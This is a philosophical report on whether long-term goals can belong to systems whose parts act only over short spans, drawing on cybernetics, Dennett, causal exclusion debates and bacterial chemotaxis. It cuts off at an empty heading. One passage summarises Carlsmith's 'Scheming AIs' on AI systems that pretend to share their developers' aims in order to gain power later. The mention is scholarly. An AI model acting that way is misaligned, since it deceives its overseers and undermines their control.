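# Can a system have long-term goals when its parts act only over short distances?

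## The question and the terms it needs

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards some outcome and continues to do so after a disturbance. People, animals, firms and some machines behave this way, and the outcome often takes much longer to reach than any single contributing process lasts. A person may take three years to write a book, but each step, such as typing a sentence, looking up a date or deleting a paragraph, takes no more than a few minutes. The nerve and muscle activity behind each keystroke lasts a fraction of a second. Yet it would be odd to say that nobody was aiming at the finished book.

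The three-year purpose may belong to the whole person, with her acts serving it. Or there may be only a long series of short acts, each with its own near-term aim, which observers label "writing a book". The purpose could also lie in something that outlasts the acts, such as an outline, a publisher's contract or the habit of starting work at nine. The same question arises for an embryo whose cells respond mostly to their neighbours, and for a market whose traders consider only the next sale. The answer may differ from case to case.

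Tenenbaum uses the same example in *Precis of rational powers in action*, a summary of his book on practical reasoning. Nobody can write a book through an instantaneous choice. The writer has to do many different things over time, she may do them well or badly, and what would count as success stays partly open. In a blog post on the theory, *Rational Powers in Action I*, he asks how good the book needs to be, how long, and by when, and he holds that people only have ends of this loose kind. The puzzle doesn't need a claim that strong. His point in *Rational Powers in Action III* that such actions are "gappy" is more useful. Someone who is baking a cake also does things in the meantime that don't help to make the cake. The gaps in writing a book are far longer and include holidays and other jobs, so an observer who looked at any one hour could easily miss the purpose. The writer could also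 have skipped almost any single session and still have finished.

One way to relate long-term goals to short-term actions is to sort intentions into levels. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, distinguish distal, proximal and motor intentions, which operate at different levels of action control. For the writer, a distal intention might be to finish the book and a proximal one to write this paragraph now, while motor intentions would control how her fingers move. The distal intention represents her long-term goal, but she may think about the whole book only once a week. We still need to explain how such a brief, rare thought guides movements she makes every second.

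### Span, distance and reach

In this report, the *span* of a process is how far its sensing, memory, prediction and correction reach in time or space. A simple thermostat switches the heating on when the air beside it falls below a set temperature, and off when the air is warm again. It keeps no record and makes no forecast, and its corrections take effect within minutes. Its span is a few minutes and a few metres.

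A *component* is a part that acts, and a *composite* is the whole made of such parts. A component is a *short-span process* when its span is much smaller than the distance to the outcome it helps bring about. The term is relative, so a year's work is short-span if the outcome is a cathedral. A *long-span purpose* is a goal whose fulfilment lies beyond the span of every component working towards it.

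The book shows that the four ingredients of span can differ. The writer can picture the finished volume, so some process in her predicts three years ahead. But the picture lasts a few seconds, and by itself it corrects nothing that goes wrong in the second year. If span were prediction alone, that process would keep the book from counting as a long-span purpose. The book counts because no single process in her both foresees the end and keeps correcting the course until she gets there.

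Span is easy to confuse with the distance to the goal or the reach of a system's effects. A gun can hit something kilometres away, but it can't correct the shell's path once the shell has left the barrel. A bottle dropped in a river may still be drifting decades later, though nobody aimed at that. People can therefore mistake a distant goal for evidence of a far-sighted part, or lasting effects for evidence of a large purpose.

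Okasha (2022) describes a good example of the latter mistake in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they appear to scan the ground before they set off. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and that this rule of thumb leads it along the most direct route. The spider follows a long route using only what it sees at each moment, even though its behavior looks like planning.

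### Temporal depth as a measure

Davoody Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose to grade kinds of goal-directedness by the temporal depth of a system's internal model, which is one way to make span more exact. They work within the free energy principle, a framework that describes self-organising systems, from cells to societies, as if they kept their own surprise low. A *generative model* in this framework is a probabilistic mapping from hidden causes in the world to the observations that those causes produce. For observations *o*, hidden states *s* and a model *m*, the system minimises the free energy

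F = −log P(o | m) + D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m) ]

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the model assigns the observations a low probability. The second measures the gap between Q, the system's working estimate of the hidden states, and the estimate that the model and the observations warrant. This gap is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. Both terms concern observations that the system already has.

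Davoody Beni and Friston allow a cooling cup of tea a basic goal-directedness, since it approaches the temperature of the room, but how fast it cools depends only on the present difference in temperature. A process whose next state depends only on its present state is *Markovian*, and they put evolution by natural selection in this class too. A person who adds milk to the tea compares what would happen with and without it, and acts on the comparison. Mathematically, she minimises *expected* free energy, which is the expected loss from an action (a scalded tongue) minus the information she expects to gain from it (she learns how hot the tea is from a careful sip). To do this, she needs a model that predicts outcomes that may never happen, and the further ahead it predicts, the greater its temporal depth. No cause works backwards in time, because a writer's forecast of next year's book is part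 of her present state, and it is her present state that affects what she does.

The proposal implies that a composite system is not an agent merely because it is large and slow. In a hierarchy of nested systems, the higher levels change more slowly than the lower ones because moving to a coarser scale also separates the time scales. Davoody Beni and Friston hold that such a hierarchy has no purposes of the fuller kind unless at least one level has temporal depth.

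Temporal depth is only a partial measure of span. It captures prediction, and memory to the extent that the model infers the past, but a system might foresee a problem years ahead and be unable to correct it. Davoody Beni and Friston sort their examples into kinds and assign no numbers. In a note, they also warn against treating features of such models as literal features of the system. If they are right, some of the depth in a composite's model may come from whoever built the model rather than from the composite.

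### Persistence and plasticity

Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the founding essay of the modern debate about goals, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), to Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to keep the idea of purpose while dropping the idea that a later event causes an earlier one. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and the final state governs what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement is orderly but tends towards no final condition, and neither does a gun, because it can be fired without a target.

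Rosenblueth and colleagues also described the limits of feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a signal is unlikely to pass from eye to brain to muscle in time to alter the strike. Feedback with too little damping overshoots, so a machine that chases a moving light may swing more and more widely until it misses. They compared this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water closer to their mouths. Prediction extends what feedback can do. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which the researchers call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target needs second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

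This account has a gap when the purpose is long-span. Feedback needs signals from the goal. The torpedo receives them because the ship is already there, but a writer cannot receive signals from a book that does not exist yet. Something in the present, perhaps an outline or a word count, has to stand in for the book, and the feedback then corrects the writer's course towards that stand-in.

Philosophers then looked for a definition less tied to one mechanism. Richard Braithwaite published a concept of plasticity in 1947, and Kodaj still builds a definition of goal-directedness on it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed the two marks of goal-directedness that Lee and McShea (2020) start from in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the capacity to reach the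 same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. The writer shows persistence if she rewrites a lost chapter, and plasticity if she could have begun equally well in the archives or with the interviews.

The length of the disturbance matters. When she mistypes a word and corrects it, she persists for only seconds, and a short-span process can produce that on its own. When she returns to the manuscript after six months of illness, no act that was under way before the illness has continued through it, so the persistence belongs to something that lasts longer than those acts.

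A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and reaches it from any side. Nagel did not want to call the marble goal-directed, so he added a third condition, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, instead interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium *attractor*. An attractor is a state, or a pattern of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere in a surrounding region, its basin of attraction. Requiring the attractor to be far from equilibrium would seem to exclude the marble, which comes to rest at equilibrium, but not an animal, which must keep feeding to stay as it is. On this definition, the system makes up for disturbances only while they leave it inside the basin. The writer may return to her book after six months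 of illness but abandon it after taking a new job. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, nested as means and ends. This fits the writer better than a single fixed endpoint does, because her aim for the morning lapses once she has written the paragraph.

Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. The two marks belong mainly to one of them, the study of processes such as a tadpole's development or a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. In another, researchers on animal cognition ask whether an animal mentally represents a goal, for example when scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching. In the third, evolutionary biologists treat the organism as if it were a rational agent pursuing survival and reproduction, and explain that female rats kill malformed offspring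 because they "know" that the young will not live.

Even for processes, Okasha doubts that behaviour is enough to determine what the goal is. Some plankton move up and down in response to light, but natural selection probably favoured the movement because of something correlated with light level, such as safety from predators. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, so the object of its goal no longer exists. People, supposedly the clearest case, often change their goals or give up. He concludes that goal-directed processes form a natural kind only if they share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the end state. Otherwise the grouping may reflect a human tendency to see purpose where there is none.

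These objections count against persistence and plasticity as an account of what a goal *is*. They are weaker against using them to identify behaviour that needs explaining, and that use is enough to start from. Whether the goal is real is a separate question, and people mean different things when they ask it.

### Three senses of "real"

A goal is *predictively real* if we can predict the system's behaviour better, or more briefly, by attributing the goal to it than by describing its parts. It is *causally real* if changing only the goal would change the outcome. It is *located* if an identifiable element or arrangement of the system carries it.

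The causal sense can be tested by experiment. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work Okasha discusses, proposed a test for rats that have learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter makes the reward worthless to the rat, then checks whether it still presses the lever. If it does, it is acting out of habit. If it stops, the value of the reward was affecting its behavior. Dickinson argues that rats pass this test.

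A thermostat can have the goal of holding a room at 20 degrees. The goal is located, because the dial carries it, and causally real, because turning the dial to 17 changes the room's temperature. But it adds very little to prediction, because "heating on below 20, off above" describes the parts in one line and predicts everything the goal would. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the dial still carries 20 degrees but turning it changes nothing, so the goal is still located but no longer causally or predictively real.

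A heat-seeking missile is almost the opposite case. Someone who knows only that it will hit a certain aircraft can predict where it will end up, whatever turns the pilot makes, without knowing anything about its fins or circuits. Yet nothing in the missile represents that aircraft. The seeker and steering turn it towards the strongest source of heat, and it has no setting that an engineer could change to select a different aircraft. The goal "hit that aircraft" is predictively real, but it is not located in the missile, and there is nothing there to change that would show it to be causally real. If the pilot drops a flare, the missile follows the flare and the prediction fails. The goal "turn towards the strongest heat" still predicts what the missile does, and the wiring implements it. A description that has predicted well in ordinary conditions may therefore name the wrong goal, so one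 has to say which goal is in question before asking whether it is real.

A device that acts over minutes can help bring about a result months away without having that result as its goal. For example, the owner of an empty house sets the thermostat to 8 degrees in November so that the pipes will be intact in April. The April goal is the owner's, and if she changed her mind about the pipes, the thermostat would keep the same setting until somebody turned the dial.

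The writer's case is harder because no outside owner knows the whole purpose. Is a long-span purpose like hers real, and in which of the three senses? If it is, how could it steer components that respond only to what is near, including *myopic* ones, which choose only by immediate or near results? Why does the *resulting outcome*, which the activity in fact brings about, so often differ from the *intended outcome*, which the system or whoever steers it was aiming for? When does a composite, such as the writer together with her outline and her editor, have a goal of its own beyond the goals of its parts?

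## The case that only the short-span parts are real, and the replies

A sceptic can accept that the writer finishes her book and still deny that a three-year purpose had anything to do with it. Her fingers moved because nerves fired. Each session began because the clock showed nine, or because an email from her publisher had worried her, and every one of these processes was over within hours. Applied to any composite, the argument goes like this:

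1. Short-span processes do everything that the composite does.
2. None of these processes has a span that extends to the distant outcome.
3. Together with their arrangement and surroundings, these processes are sufficient for the outcome.
4. If something is sufficient to cause an outcome, nothing distinct from it also causes that outcome.
5. A long-span purpose is distinct from the processes that serve it, since quite different processes could have served the same purpose.
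6. A purpose that causes nothing is only a label that observers apply.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the purpose is not one of the parts. Premises 3, 4 and 5 imply that the purpose causes nothing. From this and premise 6, the sceptic concludes that only the short-span parts are real.

Premise 4 is a version of the *exclusion principle*, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used in an argument about minds and brains. *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle as the claim that no event can have more than one sufficient cause. Some versions make an exception for overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him. Suppose that a woman's intention to raise her arm causes the arm to rise. If every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, some state of her brain was already enough to raise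 it. Her intention *supervenes* on states of her brain, meaning it can't differ unless something in the brain differs too. But it isn't identical to any one of them, because different brain states can carry the same intention. By the exclusion principle, the brain state causes the arm to rise and the intention contributes nothing. The sceptic about long-span purposes makes the same argument with the purpose in place of the intention and the short-span processes in place of the brain state.

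### Behaviour that only looks aimed

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the sceptic a good example in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. His imaginary robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that it aims to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram on every visit and never at the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to get rid of the blue. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots yellow things. Even if the robot had a side module with human-level intelligence that understood holograms perfectly, it would keep firing at them, because the module doesn't control the laser.

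Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and doesn't maximise or minimise anything. Whoever built it may have had a goal, but the code does not contain it. He also rejects, as overfitting, the idea that the robot has a more complicated goal with exceptions for holograms and lenses.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai describes a different robot that behaves in the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. This robot chooses actions for their predicted results, but its model is bad. So we can tell from the hologram that the robot doesn't effectively reduce blue, but not whether it contains a goal. To find out, we'd have to look inside the robot or change something and see what happened.

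Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to living things in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods they needed. The same taste now leads them to ice cream, which someone deliberately maximising the spread of their genes would avoid unless they were starving. The taste is suited to a distant outcome, reproduction, because people who liked sugar had more children over thousands of generations. No process in the eater plans that far ahead. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which turns the screws it was designed for but can't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw.

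These examples involve a simple machine and an inherited taste, but the sceptic's argument also needs to cover planning. Some evidence suggests that even deliberate human choices depend heavily on what is near. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the programmes were described by how many lives they would save, 72 per cent chose the one that would save 200 for certain. When they were described by how many people would die, only 22 per cent chose that same programme. The outcomes were identical, so the wording in front of people at that moment must have affected their choices.

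A more radical hypothesis is that human long-term planning consists entirely of short patterns that people learn from one another. A pupil who is about to leave school looks at universities because her classmates are doing so. A man orders a cake for next week because he has picked up the habit of ordering ahead. He would have trouble learning that habit by trial and error, because the reward comes a week later and much happens in between, but he can copy it from other people. Over many generations, people copied the patterns that had worked for others, so the surviving patterns look like the work of far-sighted planners.

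The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly introspective, and people are not very reliable about why they act, though it may still be right about where planning comes from. But suppose the baker cancels, and the man finds another baker, or borrows a tin and bakes the cake himself. If he has learned a pattern as general as "when the plan fails, look for another way to the same result", his behaviour has persistence and plasticity, even though he learned the pattern from his aunt. The sceptic has a stronger case if the man gives up. So the examples establish that observers often attribute the wrong goal, or attribute a designer's or an ancestor's history to the thing in front of them, but not that every attribution of a long-span purpose is a mistake of this kind.

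### Patterns that predict

Premise 6 assumes that a goal is either a cause or a mere label. Dennett (1991) defends a position between the two in *Real Patterns*. His first example is a set of printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some amount of random noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the block pattern and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that describing the blocks no longer saves any bits, and the pattern is no longer there, even if the same program printed the frame.

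Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Each cell's span is therefore one step in time and one cell in each direction. Yet some arrangements of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and one could in principle build a universal computer out of gliders and other such shapes and program it to play chess. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10 trillion cells. An observer could predict the chess player's next move by calculating every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. Or she could ask what a good player would do in that position and translate the answer into gliders. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or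 stray cells may break the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

This is a very clear case of a composite that tries to win even though its parts are short-span. The same test counts against attributing a goal to the blue-minimising robot. Its program is only a line or two long, so saying "it wants less blue" is hardly any shorter, and that description predicts the wrong behaviour when there is a hologram in the room.

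Dennett accepts that two observers may describe the same person by different patterns, each with its own errors, and that both may do well betting on what she does next. This is especially awkward for long-span purposes. He imagines two interpreters of a woman called Ella who agree on nearly everything but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even after the event, the interpreter who was wrong may put it down to noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which pattern was real. In the writer's case, one friend might say she is writing a book and another that she is putting off a return to her old job. For three years, they would predict nearly the same mornings at the desk. They would disagree about whether she'd submit the manuscript, but she submits it only once, so observers may get very few chances to test rival descriptions of a long-span purpose. They get many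 more with short-span goals.

In a note, Dennett also claims that finding a predictive pattern means finding a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean is more useful for predicting the crowd than the sign's colour. The example works mainly because we can change the meaning and watch the crowd change. A falling barometer predicts a storm just as efficiently, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Predictive success is therefore enough to show that a purpose is real as a predictive pattern, but it takes a further argument to show that the purpose is a cause.

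### Measuring how much a goal explains

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns the idea of a more efficient description into a measure. Take an agent that receives inputs, remembers them and produces outputs. Its *behaviour complexity*, K(b), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its outputs from its history. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a score to each possible history. For each utility function U under which the agent's behaviour would be the best possible, we count two costs. One is ℓ(U), the length of the program for U. The other is S(b | U), the number of bits needed to pick out this agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that would do equally well. The agent's *telos* is then the saving from the goal description:

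telos = K(b) + C − min over U of [ ℓ(U) + S(b | U) ]

C is a constant that accounts for converting one kind of description into the other. The measure defines the best possible behaviour for an agent that knows only its own history and considers simple environments more likely than complicated ones.

The S term prevents a trivial utility function from producing a saving. A function that scores every history zero is extremely short, but it makes every behaviour optimal, so S is nearly as large as K(b) and the saving disappears.

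Another utility function fits everything, but trivially. It gives a high score to histories in which the agent did exactly what its program makes it do, and a low score to all others. A commenter on the post objected that some agents have no utility function, such as one that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. It seems to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and no assignment of scores to the three states can reproduce that. This is correct for scores on states, but a utility function that scores whole histories can fit the agent by rewarding circling. "It behaves as if it maximised a utility function" is then true of everything, so it doesn't distinguish one system from another. The measure therefore uses the trivial function as its baseline and counts only savings compared with it. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, since any goal we could give it only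 restates what it does. The post places people somewhere in the middle, and a machine that maximises the number of paperclips near the top.

The paperclip case exposes a weakness. The post assigns the machine a tremendous behaviour complexity because it responds so flexibly to obstacles. But if an engineer built it from a short program that recognises paperclips and a planner that searches for ways to make them, its behaviour complexity can't be much more than the combined length of the two programs. The saving is then at most about the length of the planner, however rich the behaviour looks. Program length also ignores running time, which is mainly what the observer saves in Dennett's chess example, so a version that counted computing time would come closer to his idea. Two practical problems are that no general procedure can find the shortest program and that C depends on the programming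 language, which raises the question of whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### What would have happened otherwise

Stephen Yablo replies more directly to the exclusion argument by asking what a cause is. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things is shown a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red does nothing. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Yablo argues that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with no irrelevant detail, and that the proportional cause here is the target's being red.

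In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies say that F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and one patient took exactly 150 mg. Taking more than 50 mg didn't make the difference to his cure, because 100 mg would have failed. Taking exactly 150 mg didn't either, because 200 mg would also have worked. Taking at least 150 mg did, because it meets both conditions.

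List and Menzies apply the test to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so the same intention can take many neural forms. List and Menzies argue that if the monkey had lacked this exact sequence, it would probably have had another that carried the same intention, and would have reached for the same target. If it had lacked the intention, it would not have reached for that target. They conclude that the intention makes the difference, rather than the exact firing sequence. The recordings show only correlations, so they are consistent with this claim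 about what would have happened but do not test it.

A two-wheeled robot allows a fuller test. It has a setting that selects a lamp or a door as its destination. Several times a second, it compares the direction it is facing with the direction of its destination and sends pulses to its wheels to reduce the difference. With the setting on "lamp", the robot reached the lamp after a particular sequence of pulses. If that sequence hadn't occurred, perhaps because a wheel slipped on the carpet, the robot would have sent other pulses and still arrived. If the setting had been "door", it would not have sent any sequence that led to the lamp. So the setting made a difference to where the robot ended up, and the exact sequence of pulses did not.

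But the pulses come after the setting, and Kim's argument is about what the setting itself consists of, which in the robot is a pattern of electric charge in its memory. The same answer applies, because a slightly different pattern that still registered as "lamp" would have brought the robot to the same place. So the exact pattern of charge fails the test that the setting passes.

Without the camera, the robot might instead replay stored pulses. Its "lamp" setting might pick one of several slightly different recordings, only one of which gets the robot all the way to the lamp. The exact recording then makes the difference, and the setting does not. List and Menzies show that both situations are possible. They call the relation *realization-insensitive* when a higher-level cause would keep its effect despite small changes in how the lower level realises it, and they prove that the higher-level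 cause then excludes the lower-level one. In some other systems, both levels pass the test. The exclusion principle is therefore true of some systems and false of others, so settling premise 4 requires looking at the system in question.

Because the robot uses feedback to correct its course, its arrival doesn't depend on the details of any one pulse. Persistence and plasticity therefore help us recognise a goal, and they also help make the goal, rather than some microscopic detail, the thing that makes a difference to the outcome.

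This is harder to achieve over long distances. List and Menzies recall an example from David Lewis, who imagines writing a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. A rival who loses out moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived or died, yet few people would say that the letter caused the death, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection. A three-year purpose could fail to count as a cause of the finished book for the same reason. It counts only if something keeps correcting the course, so that she would have written on Wednesday if she had missed Tuesday, and found another archive if the first one had closed.

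Kim replies that causing is *producing*, a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. On that view, the pulses produce the movement of the wheels and the setting produces nothing. List and Menzies answer that Kim never explains what production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows a factor, then a man's taking contraceptive pills would produce his not becoming pregnant. Randomised experiments test for difference-making, and anyone who wants to control a system needs to know what makes a difference to it.

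I find the answer to Kim incomplete, because it shows that production is obscure but not that it doesn't exist. List and Menzies also have to assume that if the exact neural pattern had been absent, the nearest alternative would have been another pattern with the same intention. If the setting excludes the charge pattern as a cause, the robot's arrival has no difference-making cause at the level of exact charges. A physicalist then has to understand the claim that the physical world is causally complete as a claim about sufficient conditions. None of this affects whether a goal is causally real in the sense used here, which concerns only what would happen if the goal changed.

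### Causes at a coarser scale

List and Menzies restrict themselves to deterministic cases. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has developed a measure for systems that involve chance, and it sometimes gives a higher value to a coarse description than to a fine one. He calls this *causal emergence*. The measure, *effective information*, rests on an imagined experiment. Put the system into each of its possible states equally often, however rarely it would enter some of them on its own, and see how much its next state reveals about the state you chose:

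EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each. From state 4, it always stays there. If we choose each starting state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so H(next state) is 2 bits. If we chose 1, 2 or 3, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if we chose 4, it is zero. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

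If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If we choose A and B equally often, the next state has 1 bit of entropy, and no uncertainty remains once we know the choice, so the effective information is 1 bit. On this measure, the two-state description captures more about causes than the four-state description it summarises.

Critics object that the result depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state, and the example bears them out. Suppose we choose state 4 with probability p and divide the rest equally among the other three. In the four-state description, the uncertainty about where the system goes among states 1, 2 and 3 appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

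EI = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The two-state description gives the same formula if we choose B with probability p. Both descriptions yield 0.81 bits when p is a quarter and 1 bit when p is a half. So the whole gain came from raising p from a quarter to a half when we changed descriptions.

Hoel has defended the approach by comparing a good coarse description to a code that lets a noisy channel carry as much information as it can. In a later revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he treats a system's scales as slices of a single object and calculates what each contributes from how sufficient and necessary causes are for their effects, so he no longer has to pick one scale over the others. But to judge whether a cause was necessary, one must decide which alternatives to compare it with and how to weight them, so the method still requires a choice of interventions.

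One difference between the descriptions doesn't depend on p. We can predict with certainty that A leads to A, but we can't predict where state 1 leads. This supports the idea that coarse causal relations can be more reliable than fine ones. It gives little support to the idea that purposes are real, because nothing in the four-state system has a goal, and the same argument could be made for temperature or pressure.

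### Success over long distances

Another argument infers long-span purposes from reliable success. Suppose a system reliably brings about a difficult outcome months away, in a large world that keeps interfering with its plans. It would rarely succeed if every obstacle diverted it towards something else, so it must keep turning back towards the same outcome. If wanting is defined by behaviour, then the system wants that outcome, whether or not it feels any desire. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, since it gets there whatever its opponent does.

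The argument is close to a tautology, because reliable success despite obstacles is nearly the same thing as persistence and plasticity. The sceptic still has to explain that success, since a set of short patterns that works only in familiar conditions won't produce it. The argument is weaker when the world interferes less, because a fixed routine can reach a distant result in a sheltered setting. A system may also succeed because somebody else keeps correcting it, as an editor might do for the writer.

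An observer also can't tell from a system's success exactly which outcome it wants. Early humans wanted food, warmth and sex, which led to children, so an observer might have concluded that they wanted to spread their genes. But when contraception let people have sex without having children, many chose to do so.

How a system is organised internally to produce such behaviour is a separate question. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. In the *clean* kind, the goal is more or less separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so a new goal would redirect the same machinery. In the *messy* kind, the behaviour comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to say which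 parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith regards the difference as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for a biscuit because they happen to walk past the jar.

Messy systems may do very well in the conditions that shaped them. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader whose instincts beat careful reasoning in the bond market but would work poorly if he traded cryptocurrency. He also points out that even the cleanest goal-directed computation consists of smaller, local computations that don't look goal-directed. Similarly, if we looked closely enough at the robot with the lamp setting, we would find only switches. Carlsmith's point is a useful answer to anyone who infers from premises 1 and 2 alone that the whole has no goal.

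Messiness makes the causal test harder. With the robot, we can change "lamp" to "door" and leave the camera and steering alone. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because his compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he handles the animals. To give Bob Fred's goal, we would have to change some of his abilities as well. In a system like that, "change only the goal and hold the rest fixed" may have no exact meaning, and we can only ask whether changing mostly the goal would alter the outcome.

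The replies therefore support different conclusions about the writer's purpose. If "she is writing a book" predicts her next three years better than an account of her separate acts would, her purpose is predictively real, and the argument from success on long tasks supports the same conclusion. Difference-making can show that her purpose is also causally real, provided that a different purpose would have led to a different result and that enough correction happens along the way that the outcome doesn't depend on any one session. Causal emergence removes one reason to assume that the finest description must be the best causal one, but it can't show that a coarse description is of a goal. None of these arguments establishes where a long-span purpose is located. The robot has a setting that we can point to, but the writer's acts may get their direction from something outside them, from their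 effects on one another, or from a record that outlasts them.

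## Gradients and fields that direct a part from outside

A bacterium swimming towards food gets its direction from its surroundings, and it manages a long journey with a very short memory. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two micrometres long (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). It has no map and cannot choose a heading. Biologists call its movement along a chemical gradient *chemotaxis*, and it works like this:

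1. The cell *runs*. Its flagella, the long filaments that drive it, turn together as a bundle and push it forward in a fairly straight line.
2. As it runs, receptors on its surface respond to the present concentration of food. A slower chemical change in the receptors keeps a trace of the concentration a few seconds earlier.
3. If the present concentration is higher than the trace, the cell becomes less likely to stop running.
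4. Sooner or later it *tumbles*. The bundle comes apart, the cell turns on the spot, and it sets off again in a more or less random direction.

The cell has to respond to a rise in concentration, because a high concentration alone doesn't indicate which direction leads to more food. If its runs got longer wherever food was plentiful, it would swim out of a rich patch as readily as into one.

By approximate textbook figures, the cell swims about 20 micrometres a second, runs for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, and compares what it sensed in the last second with what it sensed in the three seconds before. Each comparison therefore covers about four seconds and less than a tenth of a millimetre, but the cell can keep climbing the gradient for many minutes.

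A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the cell can only swim up or down the gradient, and each tumble leaves it equally likely to face either way. Runs up the gradient last 1.1 seconds on average and runs down it last 0.9 seconds, so they cover 22 and 18 micrometres. The average gain per run is

½ × 22 − ½ × 18 = 2 micrometres

After 500 runs, which take a little over nine minutes including the tumbles, the average cell is a millimetre further up the gradient, or 500 times its own length. If the chance of a tumble stays constant during each run, the standard deviation is about 0.6 millimetres, and a few cells will have gone backwards. But the average gain grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 2,000 runs, the average gain is 4 millimetres and the standard deviation is under 1.3.

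The cell needs very little information to do this. The length of a single run provides less than a hundredth of a bit about whether the cell was moving up or down the gradient, whereas a full bit would settle the question.

A longer memory wouldn't help the cell much. It needs to detect whether its current run is going well, and information from a minute ago relates to headings it has since lost in dozens of tumbles. It also doesn't need to remember how far it has come, because its position already reflects that progress. Each run starts where the last one ended, and the cell can sample the gradient from there.

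### Field theory

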